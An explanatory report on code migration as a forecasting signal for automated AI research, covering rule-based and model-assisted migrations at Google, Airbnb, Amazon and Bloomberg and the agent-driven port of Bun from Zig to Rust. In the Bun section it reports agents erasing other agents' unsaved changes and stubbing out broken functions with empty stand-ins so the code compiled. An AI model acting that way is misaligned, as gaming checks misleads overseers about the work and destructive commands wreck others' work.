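# Large-scale code migration as a forecasting signal for automated AI research engineering

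## What is a code migration, and why might it forecast automated AI research?

Code migration means adapting existing software to a new version, library, programming language, framework or machine without changing what it does. Large migrations used to take teams of engineers months or years. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and read the results, now do a growing part of this work. Some people who forecast AI progress see this as a sign that AI systems may soon do the engineering behind AI research, and perhaps the research too.

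### Kinds of migration

Migrations differ in how much of the old program survives and in what an engineer can check the new one against. Programmers call this reference an oracle. It can be a test suite, a compiler, the original program, or anything else a person or an agent can use to check whether the output is right. The kinds of migration below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

- A version upgrade keeps the language and libraries and moves to a newer release, as when a company brings a Java program up to date. Most lines stay as they are, and the existing tests still run.
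- A library change swaps one component for another that does the same job. The new component has different function names and sometimes slightly different behaviour, but the rest of the program stays put.
- A language port rewrites the program in another language, for example from C to Rust. Every line changes. The old program still runs, though, so an engineer can feed both versions the same inputs and compare.
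- A framework port moves a machine-learning model between the large libraries that supply its layers and training machinery, such as TensorFlow and JAX, both from Google. The language usually stays Python, while the structure of the program changes.
- A chip port moves a program from one kind of processor to another, for example from Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) to Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The two chips may round numbers and order sums differently, so even a correct port need not reproduce the old output exactly.
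- A rebuild from behaviour starts without the source code. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI, a research group, developed with the testing organisation METR, an agent must write a whole program whose output exactly matches the original's, including on tests the agent has not seen.

"Port", from here on, means a migration to a different language, framework or kind of chip.

This order is only approximate. *TorchTPU* (2026) describes software that lets some programs written in PyTorch, the most common framework in AI research, move from GPU to TPU with a change to one device setting. A task that is hard to do may also be easy to check. Rebuilding a program without its source would defeat many good programmers, yet the original program is a perfect oracle for checking the result. Research code is often easier to port but harder to check. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa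 and Assunção (2026) collected 148 PyTorch research projects and found author-written tests in only seven, so the ports closest to AI research can have the poorest oracles.

### Why a port is more than translation

A very small model shows the difficulty. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the code for one in both TensorFlow and JAX. The model has a layer of weights, a normalisation step and a "leaky ReLU", a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope.

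If the programmer doesn't specify a slope, the framework uses its default, which is 0.3 in Keras' LeakyReLU layer (the version TensorFlow programmers normally use) and 0.01 in JAX. An input of −10 therefore becomes −3 in the original program and −0.1 in a word-for-word translation. The translated program runs without errors, but every negative signal passing through that step is thirty times too small.

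The normalisation step can introduce an error that is harder to spot. During training, it subtracts the average of a batch of numbers and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Keras' BatchNormalization layer sets ε to 0.001, while the equivalent in Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, sets it to 0.00001. When the variance is 1, the two results differ by about 0.05%, too little to notice. When the variance is 0.0001, the Flax result is 3.2 times as large. The port would therefore pass a test on well-scaled inputs but still be wrong on other data.

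Some Keras features have no line-by-line translation into JAX. The Keras normalisation layer keeps running averages and updates them automatically during training. JAX is built around functions without hidden state, so the programmer must pass the averages in and collect the new ones. Keras also lets a programmer attach a penalty on large weights to a single layer, whereas the JAX version has to add the penalty to the training objective by hand. Even in this teaching example the two versions do not quite match, because the TensorFlow code penalises one layer's weight matrix while the JAX code as printed penalises every parameter in the model.

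A silent failure is a port that runs without error but computes something different from the original. It is also a false success if the agent reports the job as done but an independent check shows otherwise.

### What research engineers do, and why their employers port code

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It divides the technical work at an AI company between two roles, which overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Choosing what to study takes research taste, which is skill at picking worthwhile questions and experiments and at interpreting the results. The second role, research engineering, consists of building, running, debugging and speeding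 up the code and systems that AI research needs, including datasets and simulated environments.

Toner and colleagues also arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. Porting code is software engineering, so it belongs on the bottom rung.

It is nonetheless work that AI companies need. Google is standardising on JAX, which suits its TPUs better than TensorFlow does, and still has thousands of TensorFlow models. Nikolov and colleagues, who built a system of agents to convert them, estimate that doing it all by hand would take hundreds of expert engineering years. Other organisations want to change chips because computing is expensive, GPUs are scarce, or they depend too heavily on one supplier, as Sun and colleagues explain. Chinese developers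 have a further reason, since export controls limit which foreign chips they can buy. In *Import AI 482*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write faster kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip.)

A successful port can itself contribute to AI research by freeing engineers or making more computing power available. But ports can help forecast automated AI research only if they also provide evidence about the rest of a research engineer's job.

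### The outcome and the yardstick

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work that improves AI systems. It is "full" when removing the humans would barely slow the work, which Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts at about a 5% slowdown. Takeoff is the period in which AI-driven research speeds up AI progress, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. Participants in the workshop disagreed about what would follow from heavy automation. Some expected each improvement to make the next one quicker, while others expected progress to be limited by the tasks AI still could not do.

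Forecasters often measure progress towards this outcome by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, however long the AI takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the method. Testers time people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

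p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The chance of success is one half when a = b ln t, so the horizon is e^(a/b).

Clark (2026) collects figures in *Import AI 455* that put the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. These figures apply only to the kind of task used to measure them. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer by sight. A migration that would take a team a year is far longer than 12 hours of work. This is one reason ports interest forecasters, since few other long tasks come with a ready way to check the result.

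### The inference

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest, and does so reliably enough to forecast it. The argument for treating ports as a leading indicator is as follows.

1. Large ports are long, real and checkable. They take people months or years, companies pay for them, and some oracle usually exists.
2. Ports use skills that research engineering also uses, such as finding one's way around a large unfamiliar codebase, tracing a wrong number to its cause, and making code run fast on particular hardware.
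3. AI systems master work that is easy to check before they master similar work that is hard to check, and companies need time to adopt what the systems can do.
4. Progress on ports should therefore come before the automation of research engineering.

The conclusion applies only to engineering. Extending it to AI research as a whole requires assuming either that engineering drives most AI progress or that AI systems will acquire research taste soon after they can automate engineering.

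Clark comes close to making the full argument from code migration to automated AI research. His evidence includes coding tests, the replication of published papers, and kernel writing, including the conversion of PyTorch modules into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. He connects engineering to research by arguing that the field advances mostly through the unglamorous work of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. Greenblatt raised his own forecast partly because AI has succeeded at very large software tasks whose results a machine can easily test, which lets an agent keep correcting itself. Neither relies on ports alone, and Clark leaves open how much of research, as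 distinct from engineering, AI can automate, so the inference is best treated as a hypothesis.

Some evidence already suggests that the lag between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work could be long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's newest measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. That fits premise 3, which predicts that models will succeed at easy-to-check work first. A forecaster who sees ports succeed therefore still has to work out how long it will take models to succeed at the harder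 tasks.

### Four tests for a leading indicator

A task used to forecast automated AI research should make the same demands as that research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count tests of AI research skills as leading indicators, but caution that real research has ambiguous aims, messier feedback and more coordination between projects. So a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. A port has an unusually clear aim, because the original program already determines what the new one must do.

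A useful indicator needs lead time, so it must move well before the outcome it forecasts. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to lead because capabilities precede adoption, whereas company records of spending or hiring lag. But part of the outcome may already be here. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, large automated ports arrived at about the same time as the first substantial speed-up, so they could still give warning of full automation but hardly of its beginnings.

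If code migration is a good forecasting signal, models that are better at porting code should also do more of the research engineering. Improvement in both over time is weak evidence for this, because most AI scores have risen for years and would correlate with one another whatever the cause. Stronger evidence would be that, among models released at about the same time, those better at porting are also better at research engineering. Such comparisons need care because results depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits the work and passes results between agents. A scaffold that works well for porting may do little for an open-ended experiment.

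A forecasting signal should be hard to train for, because a score loses its value as a forecast if developers can raise it without raising the skill it stands for. Ports are vulnerable to this because an oracle that can grade a finished port can also reward a model during training. Clark makes a similar point about kernels, which he calls unusually amenable to AI because success is so easy to verify. Models may also have seen the answers. Sun and colleagues left widely used projects out of their sample to limit exposure to existing TPU ports, and *Import AI 453* (Clark, 2026) mentions possible memorisation of the simpler programs in MirrorCode. A private codebase with no published port guards against memorisation, but it does not remove the advantage of training on thousands of other tasks with automatic graders.

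## How were large migrations automated before autonomous agents?

Engineers automated parts of large migrations long before AI agents existed, because manual work is slow and error-prone. Google's advertising business, for example, identifies users, merchants and campaigns by number. It originally stored many of these IDs as 32-bit integers, which cannot go above 2,147,483,647, and was using them up faster than expected, so it needed to widen them to 64 bits. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* that developers once took about two years to do this by hand for a single ID.

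Changing the declaration of an ID takes a moment, but all the code that uses the ID has to change too. Ziftci and colleagues give the example of a toy shop whose program reads the top bit of each toy's ID. Counting from zero, that is bit 31 of a 32-bit number and bit 63 of a 64-bit one. If a developer widens the ID but leaves the 31 in place, the program still compiles and then reads the wrong bit, which is a silent failure. Developers looked for such places with text searches, which could return many lines that needed no change and miss some that did. Google Ads has dozens of types of ID, used in tens of thousands of places. Migrating them all by hand would have taken hundreds of engineering years, according to Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*

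Many migrations stall because they take so much work. In 2020 Airbnb began writing all new tests for its web components with React Testing Library, but in 2024 it still had nearly 3,500 test files written for an older library, Enzyme. Deleting them would have left much of its code untested. According to Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, the company estimated that converting them by hand would take 1.5 years of engineering time.

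### Rules that rewrite code

The first tools to work at this scale applied fixed rules. Suppose a company wants to replace Joda-Time, an older Java library for dates and times, with the one built into Java. It then has to change the call `Duration.millis(500)` to `Duration.ofMillis(500)`. A rule-based tool makes the change in three steps.

1. It parses the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. Here the tree contains a method call with an owner (`Duration`), a name (`millis`) and an argument (`500`).
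2. It walks through the tree and picks out every call that matches the pattern in the rule.
3. It replaces the owner and the name, leaves the argument alone however complicated it is, and turns the tree back into text.

A plain search-and-replace would also change comments and unrelated methods with the same name. OpenRewrite, an open-source tool, avoids this by storing type information in the tree that represents the code. OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)* explains that each element carries its type, even if another project defines that type, so a rule can distinguish Joda's `Duration` from Java's. The tree also keeps the original spacing, so reviewers don't have to read accidental layout changes. OpenRewrite's *Visitors* describes the part of a rule that walks the tree and determines what to update.

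Rule-based migration scales well because running a rule on another thousand files takes almost no extra effort. A rule always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer who finds a mistake in it can correct it once for every file. PolyglotPiranha, a rule-based tool, deleted 210,000 lines of dead code and migrated another 20,000 at one company, through 1,611 pull requests (proposed changes that the code's owners review before merging). *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites PolyglotPiranha as one of several systems that handled industrial codebases before language models.

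Google also had to build tools for getting the edits accepted. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Software Engineering at Google*, that the company long ago stopped trying to change its whole codebase in one step. As the codebase and staff grew, the largest change engineers could make at once shrank, because it became harder to run every affected test and keep every file up to date until submission. *Chapter 22 Flashcards*, a reader's notes on the chapter, outlines the process that replaced single-step changes. A committee approves the migration, and tools such as ClangMR generate the edits. Another tool, Rosie, splits them into pieces, sends each piece to the people who own that code, and submits the ones they approve. Finally, engineers check for leftovers and remove the old interface.

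Rules work poorly for rare variants. Joda-Time has an `Interval` type with no counterpart in Java's own library. Google's engineers replaced it with a general-purpose range of instants, so they had to change the logic of the functions that used it and make sure the new range included its starting moment and excluded its final one, as Joda's does. Another Google migration moved old test files from the JUnit3 library to JUnit4. Nikolov and colleagues call this relatively simple for a person, but it had too many edge cases to cover with syntax-tree rules alone. When a rule would fix only a few files, an engineer may as well edit them by hand.

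### Translating Nvidia code for AMD chips

AMD's translators use the same methods to convert programs from Nvidia's CUDA into HIP, a very similar language that runs on both companies' chips. *Application portability with HIP* (Tandon, Ruiz Varela and colleagues) describes two versions. The simpler one, hipify-perl, replaces strings, so that `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`. The other, hipify-clang, uses a compiler to build a syntax tree and applies rules to it. Porting a scientific application with these tools has taken from a few hours to a few weeks.

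Developers spend much of that time on work the tools leave undone. Tsai, Cojean and colleagues (2020), in *Preparing Ginkgo for AMD GPUs*, ported Ginkgo, a linear algebra library, and found that hipify-perl misplaced namespaces, the prefixes that show which part of a program a name belongs to. It attached them to the command that launches a GPU function instead of to the function itself, which the team corrected with their own script. HIP also lacked a feature that Ginkgo used heavily to coordinate small groups of threads, so they wrote a replacement. *Lattice QCD package GWU-code and QUDA with HIP* (2020), on porting physics software, describes a similar routine in which developers run the conversion script, patch the result until it compiles, and then replace unsupported features that would crash the program.

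The more dangerous errors involve hardware differences. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while the AMD GPUs that Tsai and colleagues used run them in groups of 64. A program that hard-codes 32 can therefore be translated successfully and still be wrong. *Porting code to HIP*, a set of AMD training slides (Robey, 2025), warns that the tools neither run the program nor check that it is correct, and advises developers to search their code for "32". Ginkgo's developers had a better safeguard because their library included a slow, simple version of its calculations that they could check results against.

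A port can also give correct answers too slowly. Roth (2019), in *Experiences with the Heterogeneous-compute Interface for Portability (HIP) on OLCF Summit*, converted a suite of benchmark programs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and ran both versions on the same Nvidia GPUs. The share of lines that changed ranged from under 5% to about 45%. On average the HIP versions ran at 99.8% of the original speed, but one was about 44% slower, a problem that a test of the output alone would have missed. The original version of that program looked up how much texture memory, a special kind of GPU memory, was available. HIP did not supply that number, so the translated program set it to zero and did not use texture memory.

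Early attempts to replace these rules with a trained model brought only a small gain. *CASS* (2025) describes a model trained on hipify's output to translate CUDA. It reached 88.17% accuracy, against 87.46% for hipify, by handling some cases where pattern matching fails.

### Putting a language model inside a fixed pipeline

By 2024 Google was using language models for edits that were too varied for rules. Engineers could describe a migration in English. The instructions for Joda-Time, for example, include the warning "Interval is NOT a drop in replacement so be very careful". Nikolov and colleagues left most other steps to conventional software. They found that having the model plan the work was often unnecessary and made the system more complicated.

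In the ID migration, an indexing program started from the declaration of an ID and found the code that referred to it, directly or through other code, up to five steps away. Filters discarded irrelevant places and left ambiguous ones for developers to examine. A Gemini model further trained on Google's own code received each file with the likely lines marked and made three attempts at the change. The system rejected any attempt that altered only the spacing or could not be parsed, and had the model check whether the change was necessary. The system then built the program and ran its tests, and developers inspected the changes that passed before sending them to the code's owners.

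Three developers migrated 39 IDs this way in twelve months. Ziftci and colleagues measured the work by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one version of a file into another. The total was 93,574, of which the model contributed 69%. The model also wrote the first version of 74% of the 595 code changes the developers submitted, but people edited more than half of those, so only 36% of all the changes were entirely the model's work. Three months earlier, Nikolov and colleagues put the model's share of the code modifications at 80% and added that in most cases a person had to undo some of its work.

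The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations, including time for review and release, according to Nikolov and colleagues. The estimate is plausible, but nobody timed the work, so it relies on the developers' memory of how long similar work used to take. They had also helped shape the system through their feedback.

Besides the developers, the migration involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Two of the 39 IDs affected so many products that their owners had to release the changes slowly and watch for problems, which the system didn't help with. Those two IDs account for half of all the edits, based on Ziftci and colleagues' figures for each ID.

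In the JUnit migration, Google converted 5,359 test files in three months, and about 87% of the model's code went in unchanged. Reviewers could not keep up, so the engineers limited how many changes they generated each week. For Joda-Time, Nikolov and colleagues report a saving of about 89%. Technical leads estimated this by comparing a sample of the model's changes with their experience of doing the work by hand. The estimate covers only small clusters of connected files. The large clusters, where engineers had to plan the order of changes and coordinate with reviewers, were still unfinished.

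### Airbnb and Amazon

Airbnb's pipeline took each test file through a series of steps and ran a check after each one. If a check failed, the model received the error messages and the latest version of the file and tried again. The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Engineers then looked for common problems, picked five to ten files with each problem, adjusted the instructions, and reran everything that was still failing. Four days of this brought the total to 97%. Just under 100 files remained, and the model had already tried many of them between 50 and 100 times. The engineers finished these by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed drafts, so the last 3% took about as long as the first 97%, excluding the time spent building the pipeline.

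Covey-Brandt reports that the whole project took six weeks, against the company's estimate of 1.5 years of engineering time, but doesn't say how many engineers worked on it. If one engineer did all the work, the reduction in engineering time was thirteenfold. With three engineers, it was about fourfold. A passing test was also weaker evidence of a correct migration than it looks, because the files being converted were themselves tests, and a new test can pass because it checks less than the old one did. Airbnb guarded against this by confirming that the tests still ran as much of the code as before, but a test can run a line of code without checking its result.

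Amazon's figures are much larger and rest on more assumptions. In 2024 the company used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to upgrade applications to Java 17. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said this cut the typical time for one upgrade from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He estimated the total saving at 4,500 developer-years and said that developers had shipped 79% of the generated changes unaltered.

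AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* explains that the company, which sells the assistant, reached its total of 4,500 developer-years by counting the software dependencies it had migrated and assuming that each would have taken a developer a day or more by hand. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reports Jassy's figure of more than 30,000 applications. At 250 working days a year, the total comes to about 37 days per application, roughly in line with Jassy's 50. Both numbers are estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand, but many of these upgrades might otherwise have waited for years. The $260 million is what Amazon expects to save each year because Java 17 runs faster and the applications need fewer servers, and it does not include any saving of labour.

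### Why labour fell by less than the share of edits

A model can write most of the code in a migration while people still do much of the work. Let w be the share of human time spent making edits, and a the share of that editing time that automation removes. If everything else takes as long as before, total human time falls by w × a. With w at 50% and a at 90%, the saving is 45%. At the same w, even a model that made every edit perfectly would only halve the total, because people would still need to find the code, review the changes and release them. Google's system also helped with finding and testing, which adds to the saving, while correcting the model's mistakes subtracts from it.

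Bloomberg's experience suggests that better models alone do not remove this limit. Corchero and colleagues ran two migrations there in early 2026, using a language model for some steps and fixed programs for the rest. They generated 2,333 pull requests, of which the owners had merged 729, or 31%, by the end of June. Most of the others had received no decision, although all were at least two months old. The team had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 partway through, and this made some workarounds that had taken weeks to build less important. But the team concluded that even better changes would have made little difference to how many the owners merged.

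The quality of the oracle seems to have mattered more. One migration replaced the C++ build system, and its pipeline could compile each project and run its tests before asking anyone to review the change. Owners merged 34% of those changes. The other migration changed how Python programs were packaged, and owners had to deploy a change to find out whether it worked. They merged 11% and rejected 22%. The C++ projects were also more alike and had an engineer assigned part-time to help with reviews, which may explain part of the gap.

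Merge rates understate the benefit, too. Bloomberg's developers rejected the generated Python change in 51 repositories, but they later completed the migration themselves in 34 of these, reusing most of the generated code in 14. The migrations were also low-priority and had no deadline. An AI company that urgently needs its code to run on a new chip would presumably review the changes sooner, so Bloomberg's delays are a poor guide to how long such a port would take.

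The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much labour it replaces. Human hours per accepted change, including review, repairs and release, would be a better one, but none of these companies published timed figures for it. Even with those figures, it would be unclear how much the migrations show about research engineering. Rule-based tools were changing industrial codebases before language models arrived, and they didn't need research skill to do it. In the pipelines at Google, Airbnb and Bloomberg, the model worked within narrow limits, while people and fixed programs decided where to look, which checks to run and when to give up. A research engineer also has to make those decisions. Success by an agent that makes them itself is therefore stronger evidence of progress towards automated research engineering than a larger number of edits from a model that doesn't.

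## How did agents port a million lines of production code?

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. They had more freedom than the models in Google's and Airbnb's pipelines, since they worked out how to fix most faults themselves and wrote the workflows that divided up the work. One engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, supervised them.

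*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in detail. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Anthropic sells that model, so it benefits from a favourable account. But Bun's code is public, and outsiders have checked parts of his account.

### The starting point

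Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code for release and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is built on it. Before the port, it contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files.

Zig programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory (a leak). If they release the same memory twice, or keep using it afterwards, the program may crash or corrupt its data. Bun was especially prone to these bugs because its Zig code had to combine manual memory management with JavaScript's automatic cleanup. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, releases it when the owner no longer needs it, and rejects most code that would use it after that.

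Sumner thought a port would take a small team a year, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime, so he planned to stay with Zig and adopt stricter coding conventions. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether Anthropic's new model could do the port, though he did not expect it to work.

Bun had an unusually good oracle in its test suite, which is written in TypeScript and runs against the finished program, so it works whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions (individual checks of a result).

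Sumner decided at the start to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided to keep the structure of the Zig program, so that the Rust looked like a mechanical translation, and to leave improvements for later. The matching structure made the result easier to check, since a reviewer could compare the two versions of a file side by side.

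### Rules before code

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a rulebook for the other agents. The rulebook is 600 lines long, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, which quotes some of the rules. One bans Rust's own asynchronous functions, because Bun has its own way of scheduling work. Another forbids agents from using raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't check, just to get past an ownership error.

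Agents next built a table of lifetimes. A lifetime is the period during which a reference to a piece of memory stays valid. Rust often requires the programmer to state it, whereas a Zig programmer may keep track of it without writing it down. The agents traced how the program used each field of every data structure in Bun and proposed a lifetime for it. Two more agents looked for mistakes in each proposal. Other agents then checked the table and the rulebook for contradictions, and Sumner read both himself.

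He tried the rules on three files before using them on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two compared it with the original and the rules, and a fourth corrected it. According to a guide by Anthropic (2026) based on this and other ports, another agent translated three files as a senior Rust engineer would, and a further agent turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the codebase.

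### Parallel translation and adversarial review

The full translation went wrong within about two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some of them ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude change the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands and slow ones such as running the compiler. He then divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents on each, so 64 worked at a time. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet when they finished.

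At every stage the agents followed the same loop.

1. An implementer writes or changes some code.
2. Two or more reviewers look for reasons why the change is wrong. They work in separate contexts and do not see the implementer's reasoning.
3. A fixer applies their corrections.

Sumner compares this with human code review, where the person who wrote a change wants it accepted and someone else should look for the bugs.

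One reviewer found a bug in the code that closes a connection to another process on Windows. Bun uses a C library to close the connection, and the library needs the connection's memory until it finishes a moment later. The translated code released the memory immediately, so the library would have kept using it and then released it a second time. The port was supposed to prevent this kind of bug, but the code compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library will do.

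### From compiler errors to a passing test suite

Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 Rust packages, which compile faster, but many of them had circular dependencies. Agents decided where to move the interdependent code and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script ran the compiler on each package and grouped the errors by file, and the agents worked through the list. Gergely estimates that this took about 12 hours, much of it while Sumner's team slept.

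Some agents removed errors by replacing the broken functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did nothing useful. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

The agents next ran a smoke test, a quick check that a program runs at all. They first tried to make Bun print its version number, but it crashed at startup. Once it could print the number, they went through its commands one by one, using the record of each crash to find the fault.

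They then ran the real tests, about 100 files at a time, and put each failure through the loop. Some of these tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner had to limit what each could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Finally the tests moved to servers covering six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two types of processor. Two days after the first run there, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows was the last platform where they did.

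On 14 May the tests passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port into Bun's main codebase. The change added 1,009,272 lines.

### Fixing the process

When Sumner found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and left the code to the agents. With 64 agents following the same instructions, one bad rule can cause the same mistake in hundreds of files. Correcting one file by hand leaves the others wrong, and the agents may repeat the mistake in the next batch.

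The central principle of Anthropic's guide is that when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the developer should add a sentence to the rulebook and have the agents regenerate the affected files. The guide divides a migration into six steps.

1. Write the rulebook, map which files depend on which, and list the places where the new language needs information that the old code doesn't contain.
2. Test the rules on a small sample, then throw the sample away.
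3. Translate everything, marking any passage the agents are unsure of.
4. Fix the compiler errors.
5. Run the program and fix the crashes.
6. Compare its behaviour with the original's and fix the differences.

Before any of this, the developer needs a "judge", the guide's term for an oracle that works on both the old program and the new one. The guide recommends running the judge on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken version, which should fail.

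The last three steps all rely on automated checks to find the next fault. That suits Bun much better than typical research code, which rarely has tests. Anyone using this method on such code would have to build the checks first.

### Cost, regressions and unsafe code

The agents read 5.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of new input and wrote 690 million. They also reread 72 billion tokens from a cache, which costs much less per token than reading new input. Sumner puts the total cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, not counting his own time or any repairs after the merge.

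Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. The estimate does not look inflated, since each engineer would have had to translate and debug about 700 lines a day over 250 working days. But he says the team would never have ported the code by hand, and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The port therefore did not replace three engineer-years of planned work.

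Passing every test did not make the port correct. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke because of it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In this example, shortened from Sumner's, the program adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the expected position:

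```
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected_index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected_index);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument first and the call that adds the file always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In the release builds that users receive, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call that adds the file. As a result, the release build of Bun's development server could fail to reload some web pages after an edit, a fault that no test on a debug build could catch.

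Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and noted in a comment that a later stage would put in the real value. The temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The port also left some of Bun's code outside Rust's safety checks. Rust programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler cannot check. In July, Sumner reported about 27,000 lines in such blocks out of roughly 780,000, which he rounds to 4%. Most of the blocks are a single line that calls a C library or handles a pointer from C++, and Bun will always need some of them because it depends on libraries in those languages. Even a small share of unsafe code can cause serious bugs, because the rest of the program relies on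 it being correct.

### What the human did

Sumner describes the port as the work of one engineer "closely monitoring" the agents. His part included:

- choosing a complete, structure-preserving port, and preparing the rulebook and the lifetime table with Claude
- watching the workflows for most of the 11 days and reading their output for signs of trouble
- changing the loops when agents erased each other's work, emptied out functions or overloaded the machine
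- comparing much of the Rust with the original Zig, and checking that the reviewers were catching real differences
- deciding that the result was good enough to merge.

This makes the port weak evidence that agents could do such a job alone. The empty functions satisfied the compiler, which was the only automatic check at that stage, and Sumner had to realise that the agents were solving the wrong problem. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions later, but by then the agents would have built more code on top of them. Few supervisors would have been as well prepared as Sumner, who had created Bun and had begun it by porting another program from Go to Zig by hand.

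The port is also weaker evidence about long tasks than its size suggests. At 2,000 working hours a year, three engineer-years come to 6,000 hours, about 500 times the 12-hour time horizon of early 2026, but that averages only about four hours for each of the 1,448 files. No agent had to keep track of the whole project, because the rulebook, the error lists and Sumner kept the work coordinated. The achievement was dividing the job into small tasks that agents could do and check. Claude helped divide it, but under the direction of someone who knew what the result should look like.

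Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Gergely quotes, considers the port excellent value at $165,000 and says no engineer on that salary could have matched it. He also says that Fable performs best on hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions", and that a port with a strong test suite is one of the clearest examples.

### Objections from Zig's creator

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the day after Sumner's account appeared. Bun had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig until the Anthropic acquisition, and relations between the two projects had already soured. Much of Kelley's post, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), is about Sumner's conduct and coding habits, but he also makes several technical criticisms. Kelley says he had not believed the technology was capable of such a port, but concedes that Sumner "did it".

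Kelley's sharpest criticism is of Bun's test suite. It missed a long list of bugs in the Zig version, so he asks why anyone should trust it to catch bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

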